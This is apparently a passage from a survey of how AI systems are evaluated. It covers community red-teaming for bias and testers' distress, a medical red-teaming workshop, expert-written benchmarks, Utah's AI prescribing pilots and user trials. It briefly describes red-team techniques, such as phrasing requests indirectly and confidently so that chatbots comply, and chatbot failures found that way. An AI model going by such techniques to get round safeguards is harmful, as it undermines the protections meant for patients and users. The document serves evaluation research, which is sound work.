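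Five participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One woman said a chatbot's insults felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from society at large. A man whose attempts all failed was ashamed of having tried to get a machine to call him inferior. Others were relieved when the chatbot refused to insult them, but disappointed to have failed at the task.

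Many participants also felt stronger for having taken part. They had turned painful experience into a skill, and several took pride in a successful attempt even though the chatbot's answer hurt them. Some said they would trust chatbots less. They spoke of protecting other people, especially children, and one wanted schools to teach red-teaming. Although the testing hurt some participants, 14 of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short and most were willing to do it again, so a tester's eagerness to continue seems to be a poor sign that the work is harmless.

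The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of insults to participants' own group from the effects of reading offensive text in general or concentrating hard for 45 minutes. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants to see how long the distress lasted. Participants were asked to succeed at the task and then judged their own success, and nobody from outside the group tested the same chatbots for comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that such testing causes distress in the short term, but it doesn't show whether members of the group find more than other testers would.

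### Safeguards

Red teamers help to create disturbing material, whereas content moderators review material made by others. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that helping to create it carries its own risks. They cite an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was virtual. In other research, red teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, though those in a study by Anthropic felt positive about the work. Pendse and colleagues looked for protective habits in four occupations with similar strains: acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation.

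To protect participants, the researchers in the Korean study first screened applicants with a trauma questionnaire. They excluded seven who reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling. This probably spared some people harm, but it also removed people whom prejudice may have hurt most, so the measured distress may be lower than it would have been in an unscreened group.

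The advertisement warned of offensive content about applicants' educational background. The researchers explained the risk again aloud before the session, and only people who confirmed their consent took part. Still, it's hard for people to consent to a feeling they have never had. Conflict photographers prepare by talking to someone who has already worked with similar material, and red-teaming organisers could arrange the same for testers. Consent is also weaker in a workplace. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees may be in no position to refuse a request to red-team.

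Participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38, and one ended the task ten minutes early. Without such a guarantee, a person who needs the money has a reason to keep going. STAR paid testers for their time at a local living wage and built in rest and opt-out steps. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but a tester who stops early loses money unless the organiser also guarantees a minimum.

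Breaks limit the exposure. Kim and colleagues kept the task to a single 45-minute block, followed by at least five minutes' rest with a breathing video. Some conflict photographers think of traumatic images like radiation, where the dose matters, and watch for personal warning signs such as heavier drinking or missed deadlines. Pendse and colleagues suggest varying red teamers' projects, as employers can vary therapists' cases.

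In the debriefing, the researchers explained the study's purpose and told participants that discomfort was a normal reaction. Actors have a related practice called de-roling, deliberately separating themselves from a character after a performance. A red teamer who works from home could use a separate account or chat program for testing and leave it when the work is done. Red teamers often sign confidentiality agreements about the flaws they find, but Pendse and colleagues think these may not cover feelings, so testers from different companies could still support one another.

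A certified counselling psychologist helped with the safety arrangements, and researchers with training in counselling watched for distress during the session. Participants also received contact details for free counselling for one week afterwards. No one reported sustained distress, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reactions can appear late and that organisers should provide longer-term care.

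The researchers did not compare these measures, so nobody knows which helped. Participants completed the second questionnaire before the break and the debriefing, so its scores don't measure any relief from either. Kim and colleagues also propose two changes to the task itself. Organisers could teach testers beforehand why chatbots state prejudices confidently, so that testers are less likely to believe those prejudices. They could also count a good answer from the chatbot as a finding, so that testers can succeed without the chatbot insulting them.

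### Letting models do the judging

Organisers could spare people some of this by having language models judge the outputs, but results so far are mixed. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, gave 23 models demographic profiles and compared their judgements with those of real groups. The profiles moved the models' judgements closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially when the models judged offensiveness. A model told to answer as a member of a minority may therefore reflect that group's judgements less accurately than a model given no profile.

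In *StereoTales* (2026), researchers compared models' ratings of stereotypes with those of 247 people in the United Kingdom. The models underestimated the harm most on subjects including education, employment status and income. This is a reason for caution about using a model in place of the Korean participants, though the British raters were a general panel, not members of each targeted group. *Rating the Raters* also found that models' thresholds for calling a comment hateful often depended on which group it targeted.

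Two studies have compared disabled people's judgements with those of models. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), one model rated implicit prejudice against disabled people as less serious than they did, and another rated it as more serious. The result was more favourable to models in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026). Disabled participants agreed with a model's comments on biased language as much as with those written by trained members of the disability community. They preferred the model's comments for their consistency and accessible style, but valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human ones.

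*From Fallback to Frontline* also supports some use of models. The tested model predicted men's and women's judgements about equally well, while people were worse at predicting the judgements of the other sex. A model might therefore do better than an outsider when an organiser can't recruit insiders. It could also sort through thousands of outputs and leave people fewer to read. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) convened a workshop, described in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, on how to divide the work between people and models while protecting testers' well-being.

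### Greenwood, 2024

The Tulsa residents who had gone to DEF CON got their own event on 22 and 23 February 2024, at the Greenwood Cultural Center. Black Tech Street organised it with SeedAI, a non-profit that had co-organised the DEF CON exercise, and the White House science office. Anyone could come, but the organisers particularly wanted Black adults from Tulsa who had little experience with AI or were worried about it.

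The format was closer to purple-teaming, a security practice in which attackers and defenders work together, than to a contest. SeedAI planned to have Black Tech Street and other community advisers choose the challenges, and to hold a second day of panels with community leaders. In *Written Comments* to the US Senate, SeedAI's founder, Carson, said the event would combine red-teaming with trying out practical uses "in key areas of Black life". The organisers would then put people with promising ideas in touch with local funders.

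This mixture suits people who have never used a chatbot, but it is also demanding. One participant thought the event gave beginners too much at once and compared it to feeding caviar to a baby. *Testimony of Denzel Wilson* (Wilson, 2024) lists Greenwood among nine events that SeedAI had held but gives no count of the failures people found there. The case for Greenwood as a way to find flaws is therefore weaker than the case for it as public education.

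### The extraction objection

Singh and colleagues ask whether the public in these exercises is being protected or used as a resource. This concern is strongest when the exercises draw on people's experience of discrimination. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their marginalisation can easily become transactional. They add that companies sometimes reward outside experts with prestige or free use of a model instead of money. Inside companies, according to *Organization Matters* (2025), marginalised employees often end up doing responsible AI work as volunteers, and it rarely advances their careers.

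Even when the work is paid, a community may gain little from it. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of cultural artefacts so that a company can train and evaluate an image generator. She is paid once. The company charges for the improved product, which her neighbours may be unable to afford or to use with a poor internet connection. Textbook publishers that once consulted Vietnamese people may use the generator instead. More accurate images also make impersonation easier.

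Thuy's invented case concerns a product that people have to buy. Correcting a chatbot that employers use could help job applicants who never pay for it or even know about it. But that depends on the company making the correction, and someone in Thuy's position can't force it to and may have no way to check. Dalal and colleagues don't want communities to stay away, but they do want organisers to be open about who will benefit and on what conditions.

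The simplest response is to pay people properly. The Korean participants received the equivalent of $15 to $19 an hour, and Kim and colleagues argue that pay should reflect emotional strain and lived expertise as well as time. Fair pay resolves the complaint about free labour but not the one about control, since Thuy was paid too.

SeedAI promised that community organisations would own the data they generated at its events. An organisation that holds its own records can publish them, or repeat the questions a year later to see whether a model has improved. Owning the data doesn't give it any rights over a model that a company has improved with a copy. Wilson, testifying seven months after Greenwood, did not say whether SeedAI had kept the promise.

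Communities can also help choose the questions. The advisers in Greenwood were meant to do this, and the participants in Singapore did it by voting on categories of bias. This takes few of an organiser's resources and can improve the findings, as it did when the Indian participants chose caste. In the Korean study, the researchers chose the stereotype and the rating scale, while participants chose the chatbot and the situations to test.

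A continuing role is harder to arrange, because someone has to fund it after the event. In Tulsa, the federal government awarded $51 million to a technology hub, and SeedAI agreed to help Black Tech Street obtain computing resources and organise projects for the community's benefit. Pendse and colleagues suggest that individual red teamers could have a professional body, like the American actors' union, to bargain for debriefing time and health insurance. Members of the actors' union qualify for insurance by earning about $27,500 or working more than 106 days. A similar rule would exclude someone who tests a chatbot for one afternoon, so the organisers of short community events would still have to provide care themselves.

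## Domain experts as probers, test writers and graders

Professionals can do three jobs in an evaluation. Probers question a system until it fails, test writers choose the tasks and decide what a good answer must contain, and graders judge the answers. One person may do all three, but the jobs require different strengths. A prober must be good at spotting awkward situations, while a grader must judge consistently from day to day. Feffer and colleagues found that participants in some red-teaming exercises only write prompts, while in others different people handle the prompting, judging and reporting.

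### Probing: doctors and election officials

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, describe a workshop whose 80 participants were clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. They don't say how many were clinicians, but every table had at least one person with clinical expertise and one with a computing background.

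The organisers gave the teams invented patient notes and asked for difficult prompts that a health worker might realistically send. They ruled out commands that nobody would use in practice, such as telling the chatbot it was a racist doctor. The teams first graded each answer for possible harm to patients, disclosure of private information, factual errors and stereotypes. Six medical students then checked all the answers, with two reviewing each one and a third breaking ties.

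The researchers put the teams' 376 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT, which produced 1,504 answers. The reviewers judged 303 (20.1%) of them inappropriate. The share was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o, which came out after the workshop. All four models are long out of date and the prompts were deliberately hard, so the kinds of failure are more useful than the rates.

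Ranking the tasks by error rate alone would have put the most dangerous one, treatment plans, last. Treatment plans had the lowest failure rate, at 16.1%, and fact-checking had the highest, at 23.9%. But 33 of the 72 bad treatment plans could have harmed a patient, compared with five of the 67 bad fact-checks.

A tester without medical training would have missed many of the failures. One invented note said that a patient was "on SCDs" (inflatable sleeves that prevent blood clots in the legs), but the chatbot reported that the patient was receiving nothing to prevent clots. Another note listed a caesarean section, but the chatbot said the patient had never been pregnant. When asked for references on pain counselling, it supplied three real articles, none of which supported its advice. A reviewer had to know or read the articles to find that out.

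The teams also found that the chatbot often answered a direct question correctly but did not apply the answer in a task. It answered that nobody should leave a patient's diagnosis in a public place. But when a doctor asked for a letter about a brain cancer diagnosis to leave in the lobby of the patient's office, it wrote the letter without a warning. A direct question about adjusting a kidney test for race usually produced a caution, but a request to do the calculation with the outdated formula usually did not. Chang and colleagues advise later testers to ask indirectly and in a confident tone.

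The workshop produced a set of prompts that anyone can run on a new model, and the researchers used them to test GPT-4o. They stress that for 81 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer and at least one of three newer versions did not. This is 21.5% of all prompts and 29% of those that GPT-3.5 had handled well. These figures don't necessarily show a serious decline, because a failure by any of the three versions counted and a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. At least one newer version also gave an acceptable answer to 85 of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 had failed. The safer conclusion is that an expert's approval of one version doesn't carry over to the next.

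*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found red-teaming in seven of its included studies, and one of these teams added bioethicists to the clinicians and computer scientists. Chang and colleagues regret that they had no ethicists among their reviewers. The review treats red-teaming as a way to reduce invented facts, but the Chang study only counted them, and someone still has to fix the system to reduce them.

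Election officials did similar work in January 2024, in the AI Democracy Project. The newsroom Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, brought them together with other specialists to test five leading language models on questions that voters might ask. The experts rated about half the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. One question was whether a voter in Texas could wear a campaign hat to the polls, and no model's answer mentioned that Texas forbids it. An election official would know this rule, but a general tester might never think to check it. The project tested the models through the interfaces that programmers use, so people who typed the same questions into the companies' own apps might have seen different answers. The project is now mainly of historical interest, as an early case in which officials who run a public service judged chatbots'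 answers about it.

### Writing the test

A prober's discovery is a single case. To compare systems, or to follow one system over time, experts have to settle in advance what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is a large attempt to do this. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the scoring rules for them. For each conversation, they listed what a good answer should include and what it should avoid, and gave every item between −10 and +10 points. A language model then reads an answer and decides, item by item, whether it meets the description. The score is

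points for all items met ÷ total of the positive points

In an invented example, a man writes that his mother, who takes a blood thinner, has fallen and hit her head. She has a slight headache but otherwise feels fine, and he asks whether she can go to bed. A physician might write the four items below. Answer A recommends taking her to hospital but also suggests ibuprofen. Answer B recommends keeping an eye on her at home.

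| Item | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to take her to emergency care now | +10 | met | not met |
| Explains that blood thinners make bleeding in the skull more likely | +6 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | +4 | not met | met |
| Suggests ibuprofen for the headache | −8 | met | not met |
| Score | | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |

Answer B scores higher, although most physicians would surely prefer A, since a hospital could find the bleeding and stop the ibuprofen. The list is at fault because it has no penalty for telling the son that it is safe to wait. If the physician adds an item worth −10 for that, B's score falls to zero. An expert who writes a rubric therefore has to imagine the bad answers as well as the good one, and a prober who has watched a system fail is well placed to help.

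When OpenAI released HealthBench, its o3 model scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%. The benchmark covers only the criteria that physicians wrote, so a model with a higher score could still be dangerous in ways they didn't list.

In GDPval, also released by OpenAI in 2025, professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and completed them. The tasks cover 44 occupations and end in a product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare a model's product with the human one, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or call it a tie. Graders don't need a complete list of what makes a good brief, but their preferences give less guidance on what to fix. In the first published results, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half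 of the tasks. Stronger models have since replaced it.

The result of such a comparison depends on whether the model is compared with a single expert or the best of several. Either choice is reasonable, but "expert level" means something different in each. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience related to their tasks. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert standard. This standard is demanding because a model exactly as good as the experts would beat a single expert half the time, but the better of two only a third of the time.

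### Grading, and how often experts agree

Scores like these are reliable only if another expert would have given much the same verdict, and how closely experts agree depends heavily on the question. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems that control physical machines recognise and respond to risk. Two experts independently checked whether each answer named the source of the danger, chose a suitable next step, and asked the right question or set the right safety limits. Their agreement ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

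Experts agree much less when they judge whether an idea is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to find out whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, so they needed reliable human judgements. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety graded the proposals.

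Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partner and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the scores of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the first researcher's discussion.

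| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, these researchers agreed barely more often than the 50% expected from coin tosses, and discussion did not help overall. Baig and colleagues credit discussion combined with strong confidence for the rise from 53% to 68%, but the table suggests that confidence accounts for much of that rise. Among strongly confident judgements alone, agreement rose from 59% (76 comparisons) to 68% (65 comparisons), and with so few comparisons, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Discussion was useful for revealing that some people had misread a proposal, but other disagreements, such as whether a technique would work at all, were real.

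The published test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the label on these pairs 77% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.54 if each answer is equally likely. The estimate combines scores from different people because often nobody else had rated both proposals in a pair. For the 50 pairs where someone else had rated both, agreement was 83%.

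The 77% agreement among AI safety experts applies only to the clearest cases, after a filter removed most of the disagreement, so it isn't their overall rate of agreement. It is a fair target for models on those cases, but the best one tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached only 60%, and most of the others did no better than chance. Models can't yet take over this sort of grading, even where people find the choice fairly clear.

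Practical work falls between these extremes. In GDPval, professionals from the same occupation agreed about 71% of the time on which piece of work was better. Chang and colleagues report that they brought in reviewers to settle each case because their participants, who came from different disciplines, had different ideas of what counted as appropriate. They publish the settled verdicts but not how often the first two reviewers differed, so a reader can't tell whether the 20.1% rests on clear mistakes or on many close votes.

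### Reviewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctors in Utah have been grading an AI system while patients use it since October 2026. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of an adult's face, asks about medical history and, for mild to moderate acne, writes a prescription for one of eight creams and gels. Normally only a licensed professional may do that, but the state has set the rule aside for a year. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians review the app's work in three stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the details:

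| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Check every prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Check prescriptions every week, after the app has sent them |
| All later patients | Check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the state's conditions for moving past the opening stage, in which two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move past this stage only if physicians and the system agree at least 95% of the time and the system has never missed a "hard stop", a rule that excludes a patient, for example because of pregnancy. A serious failure returns the system to full review.

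Experts also helped write this test. Practising clinicians and a working group of the state's medical licensing board review each proposal and ask for changes, and most applicants go through several rounds. A company may suggest its own safety benchmarks, but the state must approve them.

The licensing board had to push for its role. Earlier in 2026, the state had let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, though it later removed two drugs from the list. It also tightened the rule on when Doctronic could apply for lighter review. The original threshold was 250 filled prescriptions of any kind, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. This makes sense, because a good record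 with one kind of drug is little evidence about another. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

The Doctronic pilot has produced the first results. Its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before renewing the rest. They thought 69% of the referrals were justified and the others too cautious. Overall, physicians and the system agreed in about 85% of cases. In about 6%, the system would have renewed a prescription that the physician wanted to look into further.

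The AI could still have been wrong where the physicians agreed with it. They judged each renewal from the information it had gathered, so they would have had little chance to notice if it had failed to ask about a new symptom. They also saw a recommendation before they decided, which can sway a busy reviewer.

A 95% threshold also means little unless one knows how often two doctors agree with each other. If the two physicians in Nolla's opening stage disagreed on one prescription in ten, the system could match only one of them in each of those cases, so its average agreement with the two could never exceed 95%. If the doctors nearly always agree, 95% is a modest demand. The two-physician rule gives the state the data it needs to measure how often they agree, and the result would be worth publishing.

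The number of cases is also small for detecting rare dangers. If the true rate of missed hard stops were 3%, 100 relevant cases would still contain no miss about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 5%). Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 cases, counting only patients to whom a hard stop applies. The monthly sample has a similar limit. If five prescriptions in a month contain a serious error and physicians check a random tenth, the chance that they see at least one of the five is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). After three such months it is 79%. This may be acceptable for acne creams, where the likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be much harder to defend for heart medicine.

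TechTarget also cites Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, who warns that once people have accepted a system, the company may change it considerably without the scrutiny the original received. Newer versions of ChatGPT failed on 81 prompts where an older one had not, which is a good reason to take her warning seriously. If the model changes, a pilot should probably return to its opening stage, however many patients it has already treated.

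### What experts overlook and what they cost

The prompts in the medical workshop often began with phrases like "I am a physician", and many used a lot of clinical shorthand. A patient would write differently, leave out facts that a doctor would mention, and perhaps never ask the decisive question. Chang and colleagues suggest studying whether people with different levels of expertise get different answers about the same subject. Experts who write all the questions themselves will miss the failures that appear only when ordinary people use a system.

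Experts also tend to look for the harms their profession teaches them to recognize. The physicians in Utah check whether a cream suits a patient's skin, but nobody has asked them to check whether people understand what happens to the photographs of their faces, or whether someone without a recent phone can get the same care. Charity workers, not the tax specialists, raised the problem of claimants too frightened to use GOV.UK Chat. The medical workshop addressed this limitation by seating clinicians and technical participants together. Clinicians brought ethically difficult cases, and the technical participants knew how to phrase a request so that the chatbot would comply. It would have been useful to include patients too.

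Expert time is expensive, and tests use a lot of it. In TASTE, each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone on five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them. With four researchers on each of 45 questions, that is about 90 hours of work for 92 usable pairs, or about an hour per pair. *TasteVal* paid its experts for four to 16 hours of reading before they began a task. In Utah, a patient pays Nolla about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Two physicians can't examine every case for long at $5 a month, so the company has a strong financial reason to want lighter review as soon as the rules allow it.

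Evaluations can save money by using experts only for the decisions that need them. Six students with access to a medical library, rather than senior doctors, checked 1,504 answers about medicine. In HealthBench, physicians write the rules once and a model does the repetitive checking. A second expert on every answer adds little when graders nearly always agree, as in *EmbodiSafety*, but if they disagree as often as in TASTE, one expert's verdict is very weak evidence, and the money is better spent on more graders than on more questions.

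Developer funding raises another difficulty, because the company can choose which experts to hire, which questions they see and whether to publish their answers, and its contracts may restrict what they say afterwards. Chang and colleagues give this as a reason for health professionals to run their own tests. They made their prompts and verdicts public, and point out that a company sponsoring a red-teaming exercise need not publish anything. TASTE, by comparison, is available only to AI safety researchers, on request.

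Nolla's own figures are a mild example of the problem. Its chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company also puts the system's agreement with doctors in internal tests at over 96%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Both figures may well be true, but to judge them an outsider would need to know who the doctors were, who paid them, whether they saw the system's answer first and how the company chose the cases.

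Developers sometimes take part in evaluations that produce unflattering results for them. OpenAI designed GDPval and published a ranking with a competitor's model on top. The TASTE team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and reported that nearly all the models it tested, including most of Anthropic's own, did no better than chance. Blind comparison probably helped in GDPval, since graders who don't know whose work they are judging can't favour the company that pays. But the company still controls the choice of tasks. Utah let the licensing board, rather than the company under test, choose the physician who oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, an arrangement that costs the state very little.

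## Trials with ordinary users

The clinicians who tested ChatGPT knew which facts mattered and could recognise a wrong answer. Someone at home with a bad headache may not think to mention that it came on within seconds. They may also misread the reply, or get good advice and ignore it. A system can therefore do well in expert tests but still fail ordinary users. Evaluators have to watch ordinary people use the system to find such failures, and preferably compare them with a group that doesn't use it.

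### A trial of medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited in late 2024 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Each participant read a description of a patient, written as if they were that patient. They then said which health service they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions had influenced that choice.

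Three doctors revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant's answer to the second question counted as correct if it named at least one condition on that list, even if it also included wrong guesses.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person responded to up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

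| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants given a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so in at most about 48% of cases.

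Chatbot users chose the right service in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and the researchers found no significant difference from the control group. However, a trial with 600 responses per group can easily fail to detect a true difference of about five percentage points. The models were also less useful for this question, since on their own they chose the right service only 56.3% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

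### Where the exchange broke down

Correct information got lost at two points. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers about half as often as the models had.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those people added more symptoms later. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how the chatbot could reply.

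The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. On average, a chatbot mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". However, some of the loss between the chatbots' suggestions and the participants' answers comes from the scoring, because a longer list is more likely to include a correct condition.

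The models' scores on exam questions did not reveal these problems. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

All three models are now out of date, and it is not yet known whether the gap has narrowed. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. Two randomised trials published in January 2026 concern more specialised chatbots. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one for patients moving from primary care to a specialist, and *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li,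 Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one that a community had helped to design. Neither trial repeats the comparison between a general chatbot and people's usual methods.

In the food-benefit experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers got about a quarter of the questions wrong even when the suggestions were nearly perfect. More accurate models may therefore narrow the gap without closing it. A chatbot that asked for missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might also reduce the first loss in the medical trial.

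### NIST's three levels

NIST's ARIA programme evaluates an application through model testing (a fixed set of automated prompts), red-teaming and field testing. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that the interface hides from testers which application they are using. Annotators are not told which kind of test produced a dialogue, although an obvious attack may reveal it.

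NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* asked field testers to behave as they normally would. Before each scenario, they talked to an application about any topic they liked. They then used it to learn about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal that suited their diet, or plan a trip. They stopped when they felt they had the information they needed.

Afterwards, participants rated how accurate, complete and satisfying the information was, and whether they trusted the application. They also said whether it had revealed a spoiler, ignored their dietary needs or given false travel information, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Their likelihood of acting on the information is closer to a measure of actual harm than an accuracy score is, because a recipe containing an allergen can only hurt someone if somebody makes it.

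NIST combined these answers with the annotators' judgements in what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. The raw data sit at the bottom, and each higher level summarises the one below. The choice of summary can change the result. Suppose one branch contains the values 1 and 3 and another contains 2 and 2. Averaging at every level gives 2 at the top, while taking the maximum gives 3. In NIST's three published examples, the field-testing score is the average of the annotators' and testers' figures, while the overall score equals the highest score from the three kinds of test. Good results in two kinds of test therefore can't offset a bad result in the third.

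The television application shows what field testing can add. Its risk score was 2.29 in model testing, 3.55 in red-teaming and 4.29 in field testing, where higher means more risk. The field testers reported no spoilers, so that question scored 0, but their middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction each scored 5 out of 10. The annotators' judgements alone would have given a field-testing score of 3.58, about the same as the red-teaming score.

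Annotators did find some broken rules in the television dialogues. People who have not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, but an application also broke the rules if it withheld harmless information. The travel and meal applications got lower risk scores from the testers' answers than from the annotators' judgements. A field test that relies only on users' opinions could therefore miss errors that users don't notice.

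Greenberg and colleagues consider measurement trees better suited to describing a system than to comparing systems, because the trees do not yet include advanced methods for showing how uncertain a score is. NIST states that ARIA is not designed for oversight or certification, so a company could not properly present a good score as official approval.

### Choices that decide the result

Bean and colleagues matched each group to the UK population on demographic characteristics, but everyone in the trial spoke English and was comfortable enough online to sign up for paid studies. The trial therefore probably left out people who had no suitable phone or were too frightened to type in personal details, and matching a sample on age and sex doesn't correct for that.

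Bean and colleagues compared chatbot users with people using their normal methods. For a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot, this is more useful than a comparison with people who had no help, against whom chatbot users might have looked successful. The comparison will change over time because many people's normal methods now include chatbots. ARIA's design has no group that plans a meal or trip without AI, so its scores cannot show whether an application helped.

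Random assignment matters as much as the choice of comparison. During 2025, the public symptom-checking website Symptomate let visitors choose between a traditional questionnaire and a chatbot. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 of these visits. That is far more than a trial could arrange, and the visitors had come for an assessment on their own initiative. But those who chose the chatbot may have differed in age or illness from those who chose the questionnaire, and these differences could explain any gap in the results.

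Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming conditions but about equally well at choosing a service. The choice of service seems more important for safety, since people can call an ambulance when they need one without knowing the name of the disease. The direction of the error also matters, but a plain accuracy score gives the same weight to going to hospital with a cold, which wastes time, and staying at home with a brain haemorrhage, which can be fatal.

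Participants in the medical trial completed their two scenarios one after the other. With more practice, they might have learned to give fuller descriptions or come to trust the chatbot too much. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want field tests to include repeated sessions over days or weeks.

### Simulated users

Many developers now have a language model play the user, which is cheaper and faster than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own trial. They had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and pretend to have no medical knowledge.

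The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients were ten points more accurate at choosing a service, real participants were only about two to three points more accurate. For naming conditions, the accuracy of simulated patients and real participants was unrelated.

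Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found similar problems in customer service. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. For each behaviour, they compared the human figure H with the simulator's figure M:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

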